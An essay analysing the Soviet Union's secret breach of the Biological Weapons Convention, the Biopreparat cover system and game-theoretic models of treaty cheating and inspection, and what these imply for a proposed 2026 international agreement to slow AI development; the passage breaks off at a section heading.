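# Secret violations of weapons agreements by autocracies, and what they imply for agreements to limit AI

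## Two opposite claims about autocracies as partners in restraint

In arms control, states agree to limit or give up weapons that they could otherwise build. Many of the governments that sign such agreements are autocracies, meaning that voters cannot remove their rulers in free elections. The Soviet Union, an autocracy, signed the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), a treaty that bans biological weapons, in 1972. Over the next two decades it secretly ran a very large biological weapons programme, much of it inside a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat, and never withdrew from the treaty. A government that withdraws openly at least gives the other parties notice, but if it secretly breaks an agreement while claiming to keep it, the others go on restraining themselves without getting the same restraint in return.

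The Soviet case is newly relevant because of artificial intelligence. In 2026 staff and heads of the leading AI companies began asking governments to prepare ways to slow the technology down, and it is hard to see how an international slowdown could work without China, a one-party state. An autocratic ruler looks like an ideal partner in such an agreement because he can order his whole country to stop, but he can also order everyone to carry on and keep silent.

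### The two arguments

The case for the autocrat as a reliable partner runs roughly like this:

1. An agreement holds inside a country only if the firms, agencies and soldiers there obey it.
2. An elected leader cannot guarantee their obedience. Courts can strike down his orders, a legislature can refuse him the law he needs, and his successor can reverse the policy.
3. An autocrat faces none of these obstacles, so the people under him do as he orders.
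4. Therefore, once an autocrat has decided to keep a limit, his country will keep it, and more dependably than a democracy would.

The case for the autocrat as a better cheat:

1. A government that stands to gain from forbidden work will do it if it expects nobody to find out.
2. Other states find out largely because somebody inside talks: a scientist, a journalist, an auditor who notices missing money.
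3. An autocrat can silence such people, or see to it that nobody holds such a job in the first place.
4. Therefore an autocrat expects to get away with more, and will cheat more often.

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because the first starts from a ruler who has decided to keep the agreement and the second from one who would like to break it. Someone could accept all eight lines and conclude that power at home helps rulers do whatever they intend, in which case the remaining disagreement would be about what they intend.

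But at least two of the eight lines rest on doubtful assumptions. The third line of the first argument assumes that orders reach the bottom of a large bureaucracy intact and that subordinates tell the ruler truthfully what they did with them. The second line of the other argument assumes that leaks must come from inside the country, but satellites and foreign suppliers' sales records can reveal a violation even where there is no free press.

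The second argument also weakens the first. Even if the ruler is sincere and has stopped, his partners cannot easily tell, because the silence that would hide a violation also hides compliance. They may therefore withhold the restraint he wants in return for his honesty. If he foresees this, he has less reason to be honest.

### Will, control and concealment

People who call a regime "strong" or "closed" tend to conflate three things. The first is the will to keep an agreement, meaning whether the ruler, all things considered, prefers keeping it to breaking it. This preference can change after he signs. The second is domestic control, his ability to make his own firms, agencies and soldiers obey a limit he has accepted. The third is concealment capacity, the government's ability to hide a forbidden programme from other states and its own public.

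Control and concealment depend on some of the same institutions, especially the secret police, which is probably why people treat them as one quality. But they can vary independently, and each combination poses a different problem for a partner.

| | High concealment capacity | Low concealment capacity |
|---|---|---|
| High domestic control | The ruler's will settles what happens, and outsiders struggle to learn what he has chosen. | The ruler can stop the work or continue it, but others will probably notice if he continues. |
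| Low domestic control | A laboratory or an army can carry on against orders, and neither the ruler nor outsiders may know. | Breaches happen without the ruler's approval, but they come to light and others can press him to act. |

Both of the numbered arguments assume the top-left cell. Real governments also fall into the other cells, and regime type does not determine which. Muammar Gaddafi had few rivals in Libya, but his nuclear programme relied on a foreign smuggling network that Western intelligence services had penetrated, so he had high control with low concealment. The United States, a democracy, provides an example of low control with high concealment. After President Richard Nixon renounced biological and toxin weapons in 1969 and 1970, CIA officers kept a small stock of shellfish toxin, which a Senate committee revealed only in 1975. Because the stock was so small, the case is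 little evidence of whether a democracy could hide a large programme, but it does show that officials can keep a secret from their own head of government as well as from outsiders.

Elected governments can also control AI companies. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described how Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with American export controls, and how officials' concerns forced OpenAI to delay the full release of another model. The press reported both cases. However, these restrictions concerned who could use finished models, which is much easier to police than what a laboratory trains in private.

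The bottom-left cell may be the worst of the four for a prospective partner, because a ruler there can sincerely make a promise that turns out to be false. In the top-left cell, there is at least one person whom threats or rewards might persuade.

### What a weapons agreement consists of

A weapons agreement has an obligation, which sets out what the parties must or must not do. It may also include verification, meaning ways for the parties to check each other's compliance, such as inspections, declarations and satellites. It may also provide for a response to breach, which is what the other parties do once they find a violation. They might file a formal complaint, impose sanctions or resume the forbidden work themselves.

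Verification makes cheating harder to hide, and the prospect of a response gives the ruler a reason not to cheat. Domestic control gets much less attention. Treaties commonly require each state to pass the necessary laws at home, on the assumption that a government able to sign can also bind its own people.

Parties to the BWC undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or keep microbes and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes, nor weapons and equipment designed to deliver them for hostile use. When the treaty came into force in March 1975, parties had nine months to destroy existing stocks or turn them to peaceful use. Whether an activity is allowed depends on its purpose, which is hard to see because the same bacterium in the same fermenter can serve a vaccine plant or a weapons plant. Yet the treaty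 has no inspection system. A state that suspects another may ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union held a veto. Negotiators spent much of the 1990s on a protocol that would have added inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, by contrast, has a standing organisation that receives declarations and sends inspectors.

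So the Soviet Union violated an agreement that did very little to detect violations. This is good evidence of what an autocracy can do when nobody has a right to inspect it, but weaker evidence of what the same government would do under inspection.

### Party, military and personalist rule

"The ruler" is a simplification, because autocracies differ in who can constrain the leader. In a party regime, a ruling party controls careers and policy, and senior colleagues can sometimes check or remove the leader, as Soviet leaders removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. In a military regime, a group of officers governs, as in Argentina between 1976 and 1983. In a personalist regime, such as Saddam Hussein's Iraq, no party or army can check or remove the leader. Royal families rule a few other states, including Saudi Arabia.

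These differences probably matter for agreements. A personalist ruler can accept a limit quickly and drop it just as quickly, because no colleague can hold him to it. Party leaders who decide together may be slower to do either. Under military rule, the people who would have to give up the weapon also run the government. These are only expectations, but some of them can be tested using research on regime type. China is a party regime, though specialists disagree about how far Xi Jinping has moved it towards personal rule, especially since it abolished the presidential term limit in 2018.

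### What an AI slowdown agreement would limit

An AI slowdown agreement would commit states to limiting how fast anyone in their territory develops the most capable AI systems. No such agreement exists, so its terms are undecided. It might cap the compute (computing power, mainly specialised chips in data centres) that a developer may use to train one model, or the total that a country may install. It might restrict the use of AI systems to design their own successors, which is what most worries many of the people calling for a slowdown.

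*A bilateral AI pause?*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reproduces the policy writer Dean Ball's questions for advocates of a pause agreed between the United States and China. He asks what measurable condition would end the pause, and who would decide that the parties had met it. He also asks whether Washington would need capital controls to stop Americans from funding chip factories and data centres in third countries, and whether it would have to revoke researchers' passports to keep them from leaving. Ball points out that such measures are common in autocracies. If he is right, the first of the two arguments is somewhat stronger, since a Chinese leader would already have tools of domestic control that an American president could acquire only by restricting liberty. The difference may be smaller than his questions suggest, because a democracy can adopt some controls of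 this kind. US Treasury rules in force since January 2025 already restrict some American investment in Chinese chips and AI. Ball also raises the alternative of an agreement among all the states able to host large data centres, which would leave money and researchers fewer places to go.

### Where governments stand in December 2026

The question became urgent with an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed it, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and by early August it had 1,324 signers (Willison 2026). As Nolan reported, the letter says that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress across the whole industry, and it asks the US government to support an international effort to build them. It does not ask anyone to slow down now.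 The signers mainly fear that AI systems will design their successors faster than people can understand or control the results.

A small share of the labs' staff signed the open letter. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi, 2026) gives a count by Andrew Trask from the evening of publication: 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind, based on company sizes from LinkedIn. Senior people signed at a higher rate. The signers turned to governments because, they argue, a company that slowed down alone would lose ground to less cautious rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting although both would gain from cooperating. States are in much the same position towards one another.

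On 12 September Amodei went further and called on AI companies to advance their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI said they agreed. Neither Washington nor Beijing took up the proposal. President Donald Trump called the warnings exaggerated (NPR, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026) and told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded to the same calls by warning against "fear-mongering" (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026).

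A day later, Guo also said that China takes the risks of AI seriously, wants prompt safeguards to keep it from getting out of control, and regards the United Nations as the main channel for governing it, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). Rao's *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026) describes an essay in which China's minister of state security listed six principal risks of AI, including one to the security of the political regime itself. That risk gives the Chinese leadership its own reason to keep AI under control, whatever foreigners do, but keeping AI under control is compatible with developing it at full speed.

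At a summit in Washington in late September, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence", and to open a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it remained unclear what would count as an incident. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. By November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to also exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the syndicated story *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

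The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should go ahead on an AI system's decision without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same interview he said that American companies had to keep their lead and that China was probably many years behind in its own chips. A government that thinks it is so far ahead will not be eager to pause development. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the military pledge will work. For now, like the BWC, it is an obligation with no announced means of verification.

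Britain has proposed something broader. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes to conclude during the UK's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives its four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
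- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents to governments and the public.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The third is a kind of verification, but it applies to companies, and foreign governments would accept the results only if they trusted whoever carried it out. None of the four limits the pace of development, and the proposal does not specify what would happen to a state that ignored them. The UK's AI Security Institute plans to publish draft standards for discussion before the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year.

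## Why a government signs an agreement and then breaks it

On 16 December 1971 the UN General Assembly approved the text of the BWC, which stemmed from a Soviet draft, by 110 votes to none with one abstention, according to Tuzmukhamedov's introduction to the treaty. At almost the same moment, according to Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the Central Committee of the Soviet Communist Party approved a massive expansion of the country's programme to make the weapons that the treaty banned. The Soviet leaders were therefore pursuing the treaty and the weapons together, rather than signing in good faith and changing their minds later. Some of their diplomats may still have negotiated honestly, because very few civilian officials knew of the programme.

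### How the treaty came to have no inspections

Britain started the negotiation on 10 July 1969, when Fred Mulley, a Foreign Office minister, presented a draft treaty to the disarmament conference in Geneva. The draft covered only biological weapons, because the British government thought agreement on chemical weapons was further off. CBW Events' *July 2019 selections* (2019) reproduces the text. Parties would have promised never to use or produce biological weapons, and not to conduct or permit research aimed at producing them. A party that thought someone had attacked it with such weapons could ask the UN Secretary-General to investigate, but one that only suspected another of secret production had to go to the Security Council.

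On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up its biological weapons, and by 1972 it had largely done so. Throughout 1970 the Soviet government still opposed a separate treaty on biological weapons. It insisted on a single agreement that also covered chemical weapons, as did many non-aligned countries. On 30 March 1971 it reversed itself and presented its own draft treaty on biological weapons and toxins.

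Moscow's reasons for the reversal can only be inferred. In *Shift in Soviet CBW Arms Control Position at Geneva*, a note he wrote for the White House that day, Guhin thought Moscow was assuming that the United States would soon ratify the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 ban on using chemical and biological weapons in war. The Soviet ambassador had hinted at such a link. If so, Moscow was too optimistic, because the Senate ratified neither the Protocol nor the BWC in Nixon's first term, according to the State Department's historians. Suresh's *Forging the Biological Weapon Convention* treats the reversal as diplomacy by a government that never intended to comply. The timing of the secret decision fits this view, but no available document proves the intention.

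The Americans agreed to work from the Soviet draft, and in August 1971 the two governments submitted identical texts. These dropped the research ban. They also dropped the outright ban on use and the procedure for complaints to the Secretary-General, as the British minister Joseph Godber told Parliament that November (Hansard, 1971). Without the research ban, a laboratory could legally study dangerous microbes and then move into forbidden development without any visible change in its work.

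The British draft provided for investigations after a complaint but had no routine inspections. In *Negotiation of a Convention Banning Biological Weapons*, Kissinger told Nixon in the spring of 1971 that neither the British nor the Soviet version provided for on-site verification. The draft does not support Leitenberg's 2014 statement to Congress that the American and Soviet negotiators also deleted on-site verification from it. The investigations would have done little about secret production, because the Security Council had to request them and the Soviet Union could veto the request. A secret Soviet programme would therefore have been about as safe under the British draft as under the final text.

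The British and American governments had each decided against inspections before the Soviet government had to refuse them. George Thomson, a colleague of the Foreign Secretary, explained the British view eight days before Nixon's announcement, in an answer recorded in Hansard's *Geneva Disarmament Committee Draft Treaty* (1969). He said that inspections would have to be so intrusive that many states would reject them, and that they would still give "no guarantee against clandestine production". Kissinger reported a similar view from the American agencies, that inspections could work only if they were extraordinarily intrusive, "to us as well as to the USSR", so complaint procedures were the only system obtainable. He added that these procedures were "hence adequate" for these particular weapons.

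That last step works only if biological weapons are of little use, as Kissinger believed. The United States had also already given them up, so the treaty required almost nothing more of it and bound other countries to give them up too. The United States therefore had little reason to hold out for better terms. Meanwhile, people in Moscow were persuading their leaders that biological weapons could be very useful.

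### Who wanted the programme

The Soviet records are closed. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) gives the fullest account of the decision, but it relies heavily on interviews with former Biopreparat scientists, none of whom had the clearance to know what the top leadership discussed. Their account puts a scientist at the centre of events, which may partly reflect who was willing to talk.

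By the late 1960s the existing Soviet biological weapons programme, which dated from 1928, was in trouble. One veteran recalled that the military command considered closing it. Senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made it redundant, and Soviet biology was too weak to improve it. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who had won over Stalin and then Khrushchev with doctored results, had used their support to suppress modern genetics in Soviet teaching and research until 1964. A few geneticists survived by taking jobs under false pretences in physics and chemistry institutes. In the early 1970s, most Soviet microbiologists still did not understand molecular biology.

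Yuri Ovchinnikov, a protein chemist, saw a way to repair the damage. He became a full member of the Academy of Sciences in his mid-thirties and was soon one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the Communist Party's highest decision-making body. He probably learned early about genetic engineering through his Western contacts, and he feared that the Soviet Union would fall hopelessly behind. According to Vladimir Pasechnik, the first scientist to defect from the biological weapons programme, Ovchinnikov sent the Central Committee a memorandum in 1970 or early 1971 urging it to apply the new biology to weapons. He reportedly modelled it on a 1938 memorandum in which a physicist urged Stalin to acquire nuclear weapons. Pasechnik never read Ovchinnikov's memorandum, but learned its contents from friends in the Academy.

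Former colleagues also say Ovchinnikov remarked that the Central Committee would pay nothing for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". He may never have said it, but it matches what several scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas. They said that weapons did not interest him personally and that he wanted influence, and money to distribute to the laboratories he favoured. He got both. A top-secret edict of 1971 gave priority to military biotechnology and ordered the creation of Biopreparat, and in 1974 an open edict extended the new methods to medicine, farming and industry. The present director of his old institute dates the first of the governing decrees to 1973 and counts five Academy institutes, including his own, among the main recipients of the work.

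Ovchinnikov needed an ally in the armed forces. Colonel-General Yefim Smirnov, a military doctor, had run the biological programme since the 1950s and had to defend it against officers who said it solved no problems. Genetic engineering let him answer them, because scientists could offer plague bacteria that resisted common antibiotics, or a smallpox virus deadlier than the natural one.

The General Staff, the military's planning body, had the final say on new weapons. One of its senior officers later recalled that Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, disliked military questions so much that he trembled during nuclear exercises. Brezhnev left decisions about forces to the Ministry of Defence, but he could still settle an argument by letting his view be known. Officials would then tell one another that "there is an opinion" and carry it out without asking whether it was sound. This was a form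 of domestic control, but it allowed a few enthusiasts with access to the leader to commit the whole state to their project.

The generals' purpose for the weapons is less certain. The General Staff thought the United States was ahead in the strategic balance, and Soviet troops had fought Chinese troops on the border in 1969. Former weapons scientists supposed that smallpox or plague would kill Americans who survived a nuclear exchange, or that a non-contagious agent would offset China's advantage in numbers. Zilinskas presents these as educated guesses. He is more confident that the General Staff valued surprise, because an enemy who did not know about a weapon could not prepare vaccines or treatments against it.

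The Military-Industrial Commission, which coordinated the Soviet arms industries, seems to have joined the programme later. None of the defence ministries worked in modern biotechnology, and Zilinskas thinks the original decision largely bypassed the Commission. But the Commission became essential once the programme existed. According to Leitenberg, its senior officials kept the work going, along with a small group of Academy scientists and a new directorate of the General Staff. Presumably they had acquired budgets and factories they did not want to lose.

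The Soviet Union could have refused to sign, and it did not need a treaty to make the Americans disarm, because they were already doing so. One possible reason it signed was détente, the easing of relations with the United States that led to the Nixon–Brezhnev summit of May 1972. Brezhnev reportedly told a Politburo meeting in 1971 that communists had "to string along with the capitalists for a while" to get their credits and technology, while continuing large military programmes. Signing on 10 April 1972 helped détente, and the secret programme may have reassured colleagues who distrusted it. Signing also had a military disadvantage, since a state cannot deter anyone with a weapon it denies having. One of the six factors Zilinskas lists behind the decision is that the leadership thought the programme would very likely stay secret.

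### Whether Moscow believed that Washington was cheating

The KGB, the Soviet security service, justified the biological weapons program to its scientists by telling them that the United States was still developing such weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Every weapons scientist Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had attended briefings where the KGB said this. If Soviet leaders believed it, they were breaking the treaty because they thought the United States had already broken it or was about to.

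Some Soviet officials may well have believed that the United States still had a secret biological weapons programme. A secret Soviet decree of August 1967 reviewed the American programme, which was real and large at the time, and called for preparations to match it. When the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons laboratories in August 1972, he complained that the visit was superficial. Soviet officers also tended to assume that a censor had approved American publications. In 1970 a US Army journal ran an article about "ethnic weapons" that would harm only certain populations, which these officers would have seen as a sign of official interest.

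The United States made the suspicion worse. According to Leitenberg, the FBI and the US Army had been feeding false information about chemical and biological research to Soviet intelligence since 1965 to mislead Soviet weapons scientists. They continued after Nixon's announcement, and a double agent passed on the claim that a covert American programme still existed. The White House's National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. Ovchinnikov probably wrote his memorandum while the messages were still being sent.

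In their 2012 book, Leitenberg and Zilinskas called the disinformation operation "a horrendous mistake" and thought it might have reinforced an existing Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports that they also suggested the operation may have led to a great expansion of anthrax production. In 2014, Leitenberg told Congress he had interviewed former Politburo staff, Foreign Ministry officials and senior weapons scientists, and had concluded that the disinformation did not affect the decision to violate the treaty.

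Both positions can be true if the false messages affected how much anthrax the Soviet Union made and how far officials believed their own briefings, but not whether the programme went ahead. But there is little evidence for Leitenberg's conclusion. The Central Committee papers he obtained date from 1986 to 1992 and do not mention the operation, and few of the people who made the 1971 decision have spoken about it.

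Soviet intelligence never found a covert American programme in the two decades after 1971, yet the Soviet programme kept growing. Zilinskas thinks that the heads of the intelligence services must have known from their raw reports that there was no American programme. This counts against belief in American cheating as the main cause, though not decisively, because a suspicious government can treat missing evidence as proof of good concealment, as American analysts did with Iraq before the 2003 war. Most likely the belief helped Smirnov win over doubters and kept scientists working. The programme's promoters had their own reasons for supporting it, and military intelligence habitually exaggerated American capabilities in ways that brought in funding.

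### When cheating pays

The general problem can be put as a simple calculation. Take the value of keeping an agreement as zero. A ruler who cheats gains G if nobody finds out and loses L if somebody does. If the probability of detection is p, his expected return from cheating is (1 − p)G − pL, which is positive when

p < G / (G + L)

If G is 1 and L is 4, exposure would hurt him four times as much as success would help, and the threshold is 1/5, or 20%. At a 10% chance of detection, cheating is worth 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, and at 30% it is worth 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5. Nobody knows the true figures for any real case, but under this formula even a severe punishment does little to deter cheating if detection is unlikely enough.

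Secret programmes run for years, and every year gives outsiders another chance. If the chance of discovery in any one year is q, and the years are independent, the chance of discovery by year T is

1 − (1 − q)^T

If q is 4%, this comes to about 52% over 18 years, roughly the time between the Soviet decision of 1971 and Pasechnik's defection in 1989. That is far above the 20% threshold, so the Soviet leaders may seem to have made a bad bet.

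Whether they did depends on when the gain arrives. If a weapon is worth nothing until it is finished, the ruler has to stay undetected throughout development. At 4% a year, he faces an 18% chance of discovery over five years and 22% over six. The risk is worth taking only below 20%, so a five-year project is just worth it and a six-year project is not. But a standing arsenal is useful in every year in which war might break out, so the ruler can decide each year whether to keep it. If G is now one year's benefit, he should continue as long as q, the chance of discovery in a single year, is below 20%. At 4% he would continue indefinitely, even though somebody would probably catch his country in the end. The Soviet programme looks more like this case, so its eventual exposure does not show that starting it was a miscalculation.

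The ruler may also be out of power by the time the violation is exposed. Brezhnev died in 1982, when the cumulative chance of exposure in this example would have been about 36%, and Mikhail Gorbachev had to deal with the exposure. Elected leaders leave office sooner, so it should be even easier for them to pass the loss to a successor. But that successor often comes from a rival party and may be glad to reveal what they did.

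Regime type could change each of the terms. Censorship and secret police should lower q, and halving it to 2% would cut the 18-year chance of discovery from 52% to 30%. L includes the political damage a leader suffers at home for breaking a public promise, and a ruler whom voters cannot remove may escape much of it. If L fell from 4 to 2, the threshold would rise from 20% to 33%. G might be larger where weapons enthusiasts face little independent review, as in Moscow. But foreign governments may respond by spying harder on a closed state, which would raise q again. Other states can also impose the same sanctions on any violator, whether it is a democracy or an autocracy.

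The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, so detection depended on spies, defectors and accidents, and any country that cheated was unlikely to be caught. The Soviet Union also risked little punishment if it was caught, because it could veto action by the UN Security Council.

The calculation leaves out several things that mattered in 1971. One is that the ruler may not know whether the others are complying. If he thinks they are cheating, he expects complying to bring a loss, D, rather than zero. Cheating is then the better choice when p is below (G + D)/(G + L). With D at 1 and the other numbers unchanged, the threshold doubles to 40%. False information that the other side is cheating can therefore tempt a government to cheat when it would otherwise have complied.

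It also assumes that the same person gains from cheating and suffers the loss if caught. Ovchinnikov's gain was a rebuilt science, and most of the damage from exposure would have fallen on the state's reputation. For someone whose loss would be a tenth of his gain, cheating is worthwhile until the chance of detection reaches 91%. A ruler might therefore prefer to comply while his advisers have good reason to recommend cheating. Those advisers also supply many of his estimates of the gain and the chance of detection.

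Finally, the risk of discovery deters a violator only if discovery would come before breakout, the point at which the violator's advantage has become too large for the others to undo. After that, they can no longer impose much of L. If breakout takes three years and the yearly detection risk is 4%, the chance of detection before breakout is about 12%, however likely discovery is later.

### Why an honest government may refuse inspectors

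*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that inspections, the obvious way to raise the chance of detecting a violation, often fail because they expose a state's military vulnerabilities. Inspectors who check a military base for banned weapons also learn how to attack it. A state may therefore refuse inspections even if it has nothing forbidden to hide.

Their model has two states. One might arm in secret, and the other watches it and can respond by arming too, or by going to war. In each period the arming state chooses whether to invest in weapons, and the watching state may or may not notice. Without inspectors, an agreement holds only if

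δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. λ is the chance that one period's effort produces the weapon, W is what the state could then expect to get, V is what it would get if the agreement collapsed, k is the cost of the effort, and δ discounts the future. On the left, τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded, and S is what the two sides together save by avoiding an arms race or a war. The simpler calculation above took L as given. Here the punishment for cheating is the loss of a reward that can never exceed S, because the other side would rather abandon the agreement than give more. The faster a weapon can be built and the more it would shift the balance of power, the better the monitoring has to be.

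Letting inspectors in raises τ. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspection had no other effect, some level of it would always make an agreement possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. But inspection may also improve the watching state's prospects in a war, and at some point that state would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the agreement. So there is a minimum level of openness, below which the arming state would cheat, and a maximum, above which the arming state would not be safe. If the minimum exceeds the maximum, no agreement can work.

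Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's most striking case. Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996, planning to resume them once sanctions ended, but he still obstructed inspectors. The office that had hidden his weapons work also ran his personal security, and he lived in palaces large enough to conceal weapons, so inspections could reveal how to attack him. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. His officials discussed this danger on tapes that American forces later captured. Most senior officials in Washington took his obstruction as a sign of guilt. Coe and Vaynman make a good case that fear for the regime explains the obstruction, but the evidence cannot establish their further conclusion that there would have been no war in 2003 without that fear.

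They expect closed states to find inspections harder to accept. If the army owns the factories and the government hides corruption or dissent, a visit may expose all of it. Inspectors learn little extra in a country where newspapers already report on the economy and the armed forces, and private firms own the relevant sites. If an autocracy would turn inspectors away whether or not it was cheating, its refusal is poor evidence of cheating.

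Open states also refuse inspections. Between the world wars Britain resisted inspections of its forces, partly because the Admiralty feared that France and others would see how low its stocks of war material had fallen. In 1971 American agencies disliked the idea of intrusive inspections at home as well as in the Soviet Union. States also do not want to restrict technology with valuable civilian uses, as *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) points out, and biology has many such uses.

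The BWC does not contradict Coe and Vaynman's theory, even though the two superpowers signed it when outside intelligence could not reveal a hidden laboratory and inspections were unacceptable. Coe and Vaynman define a "deal" as a situation in which neither side actually arms, and the BWC did not produce one. Washington accepted a treaty it could not verify because it thought there was little to gain from breaking it. The theory also assumes that enough access can always show whether a state is complying. Thomson's warning of 1969 suggests that biology may be an exception, because even very intrusive visits might miss a production line.

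The theory treats each state as a single actor, but the Soviet Union's later experience shows the limits of that assumption. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere and at any time to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles. Moscow refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept such inspections either. Talks resumed in 1985, and the negotiators settled on much narrower access, including a sensor at a missile factory that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Gorbachev's colleagues had meanwhile concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. It seems that a ruler may have to work out whether his military's security objections are genuine before deciding what access to offer foreigners.

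Political change of this kind can make an agreement more likely. Vaynman, who counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that upheaval inside a state makes its rivals less sure of what it wants. Rivals that were certain it would cheat may now think an agreement worth trying, but only with intrusive monitoring as insurance. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the missile treaty in December 1987 on roughly those terms. The Soviet government admitted American inspectors to its missile sites while it was still hiding its biological weapons programme.

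## How the Soviet Union hid the programme

The programme was too large to hide in one place. *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (Smithson, 2025) counts 40 to 50 facilities and about 65,000 scientists, engineers and technicians. Roughly 30,000 of them worked in Biopreparat, 15,000 under the Ministry of Defence, 10,000 under the Ministry of Agriculture and about 10,000 elsewhere. *Bioweapons from Russia* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1999) gives a total of 70,000, with 40,000 in Biopreparat. *Will plague and pox be the weapons of choice in future?* (Times Higher Education) puts most estimates between 25,000 and 60,000.

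The two highest counts are not independent, because both rely largely on Ken Alibek, an army doctor who became first deputy chief of Biopreparat and left for the United States in 1992. His memoir, *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman 1999), gives a third set of figures: more than 60,000 people in the late 1980s, about 30,000 of them in Biopreparat, and spending of close to a billion dollars in 1990. The number of facilities depends on what is counted. Smithson's own breakdown by ministry adds up to more than 70, presumably because weapons work was secondary at many institutes.

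The military part of the programme is the hardest to measure, because nearly all the insiders who have talked came from Biopreparat. The Federation of American Scientists notes that Russia has since made it a crime to disclose anything about the programme. In another article, Zilinskas calls the Defence Ministry's part the larger and more important one, which is hard to reconcile with staff figures that give Biopreparat twice as many people. The rest of this section therefore describes Biopreparat better than it describes the army's own laboratories.

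### A real business as cover

Officially, Biopreparat developed vaccines, pesticides, and laboratory and hospital equipment. This cover was convincing because it was partly true. Many of its plants made veterinary and pharmaceutical products for sale at home and abroad, and Rimmington interviewed British bioscience companies that had dealt with it for *The Soviet Union's Invisible Weapons of Mass Destruction*. Leitenberg estimates in lecture slides for the University of Maryland that about 15% of the work was genuinely civilian. The institutes did this civilian work partly to have something to tell the local population.

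The army ran Biopreparat from behind this front. Its Fifteenth Directorate, which was in charge of biological weapons, funded and supervised Biopreparat and supplied most of its staff. The officers passed as civilians. Alibek, a colonel, carried two versions of his identity card, only one of which showed his rank. When he first reported for duty in 1975, at a plant near Omutninsk, his commanding officer reprimanded him for arriving in uniform. More than 10,000 people lived and worked in the complex, which had a school and looked like any other self-contained Soviet factory settlement. Its gate guards wore plain clothes. The production workers who taught the young officers to run the pesticide line did not know why the officers were learning it.

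This kind of cover suited a treaty that allows or bans work depending on its purpose. Omutninsk did make pesticides, so an outsider who identified it as a pesticide factory would have been right and had no grounds for complaint.

### Division among the ministries

The government spread the work across a large part of the Soviet state. The Ministry of Defence had its own institutes, a test site on an island in the Aral Sea, and the weapon stockpiles. The Ministry of Agriculture worked on weapons against crops and livestock. About a dozen institutes under the Ministry of Health, which existed to control plague and other natural epidemics, also watched for microbes of military interest. Five institutes of the Academy of Sciences did basic research. An interagency council, formally attached to the Academy, coordinated the work, and each ministry had a separate office that kept the weapons work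 apart from its other work.

Other agencies handled work that might have exposed the programme. The state planning committee had a special department for the programme's budget, led by a general, so that ordinary civilian planners never saw the figures. The Ministry of External Trade bought equipment and animals abroad under false pretences. The Ministry of Justice had special judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers for the programme's staff.

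Because of the secrecy, people could contribute to the programme without knowing it. An institute in Vilnius studied enzymes for genetic research, and Alibek and Handelman say that other facilities used its results in weapons work without telling the institute's officials.

Zilinskas writes that even in the General Staff only a few people knew of the biological programme, which was classified more highly than the nuclear one because the treaty was about to make it illegal. He points out that the word "biological" never appears in a large American study of Soviet war planning based on interviews with senior planners between 1990 and 1993, though some of those planners may have known and kept quiet. Politburo papers referred to the programme as "special problems", which would have meant nothing to a clerk who came across it.

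### Four levels of access

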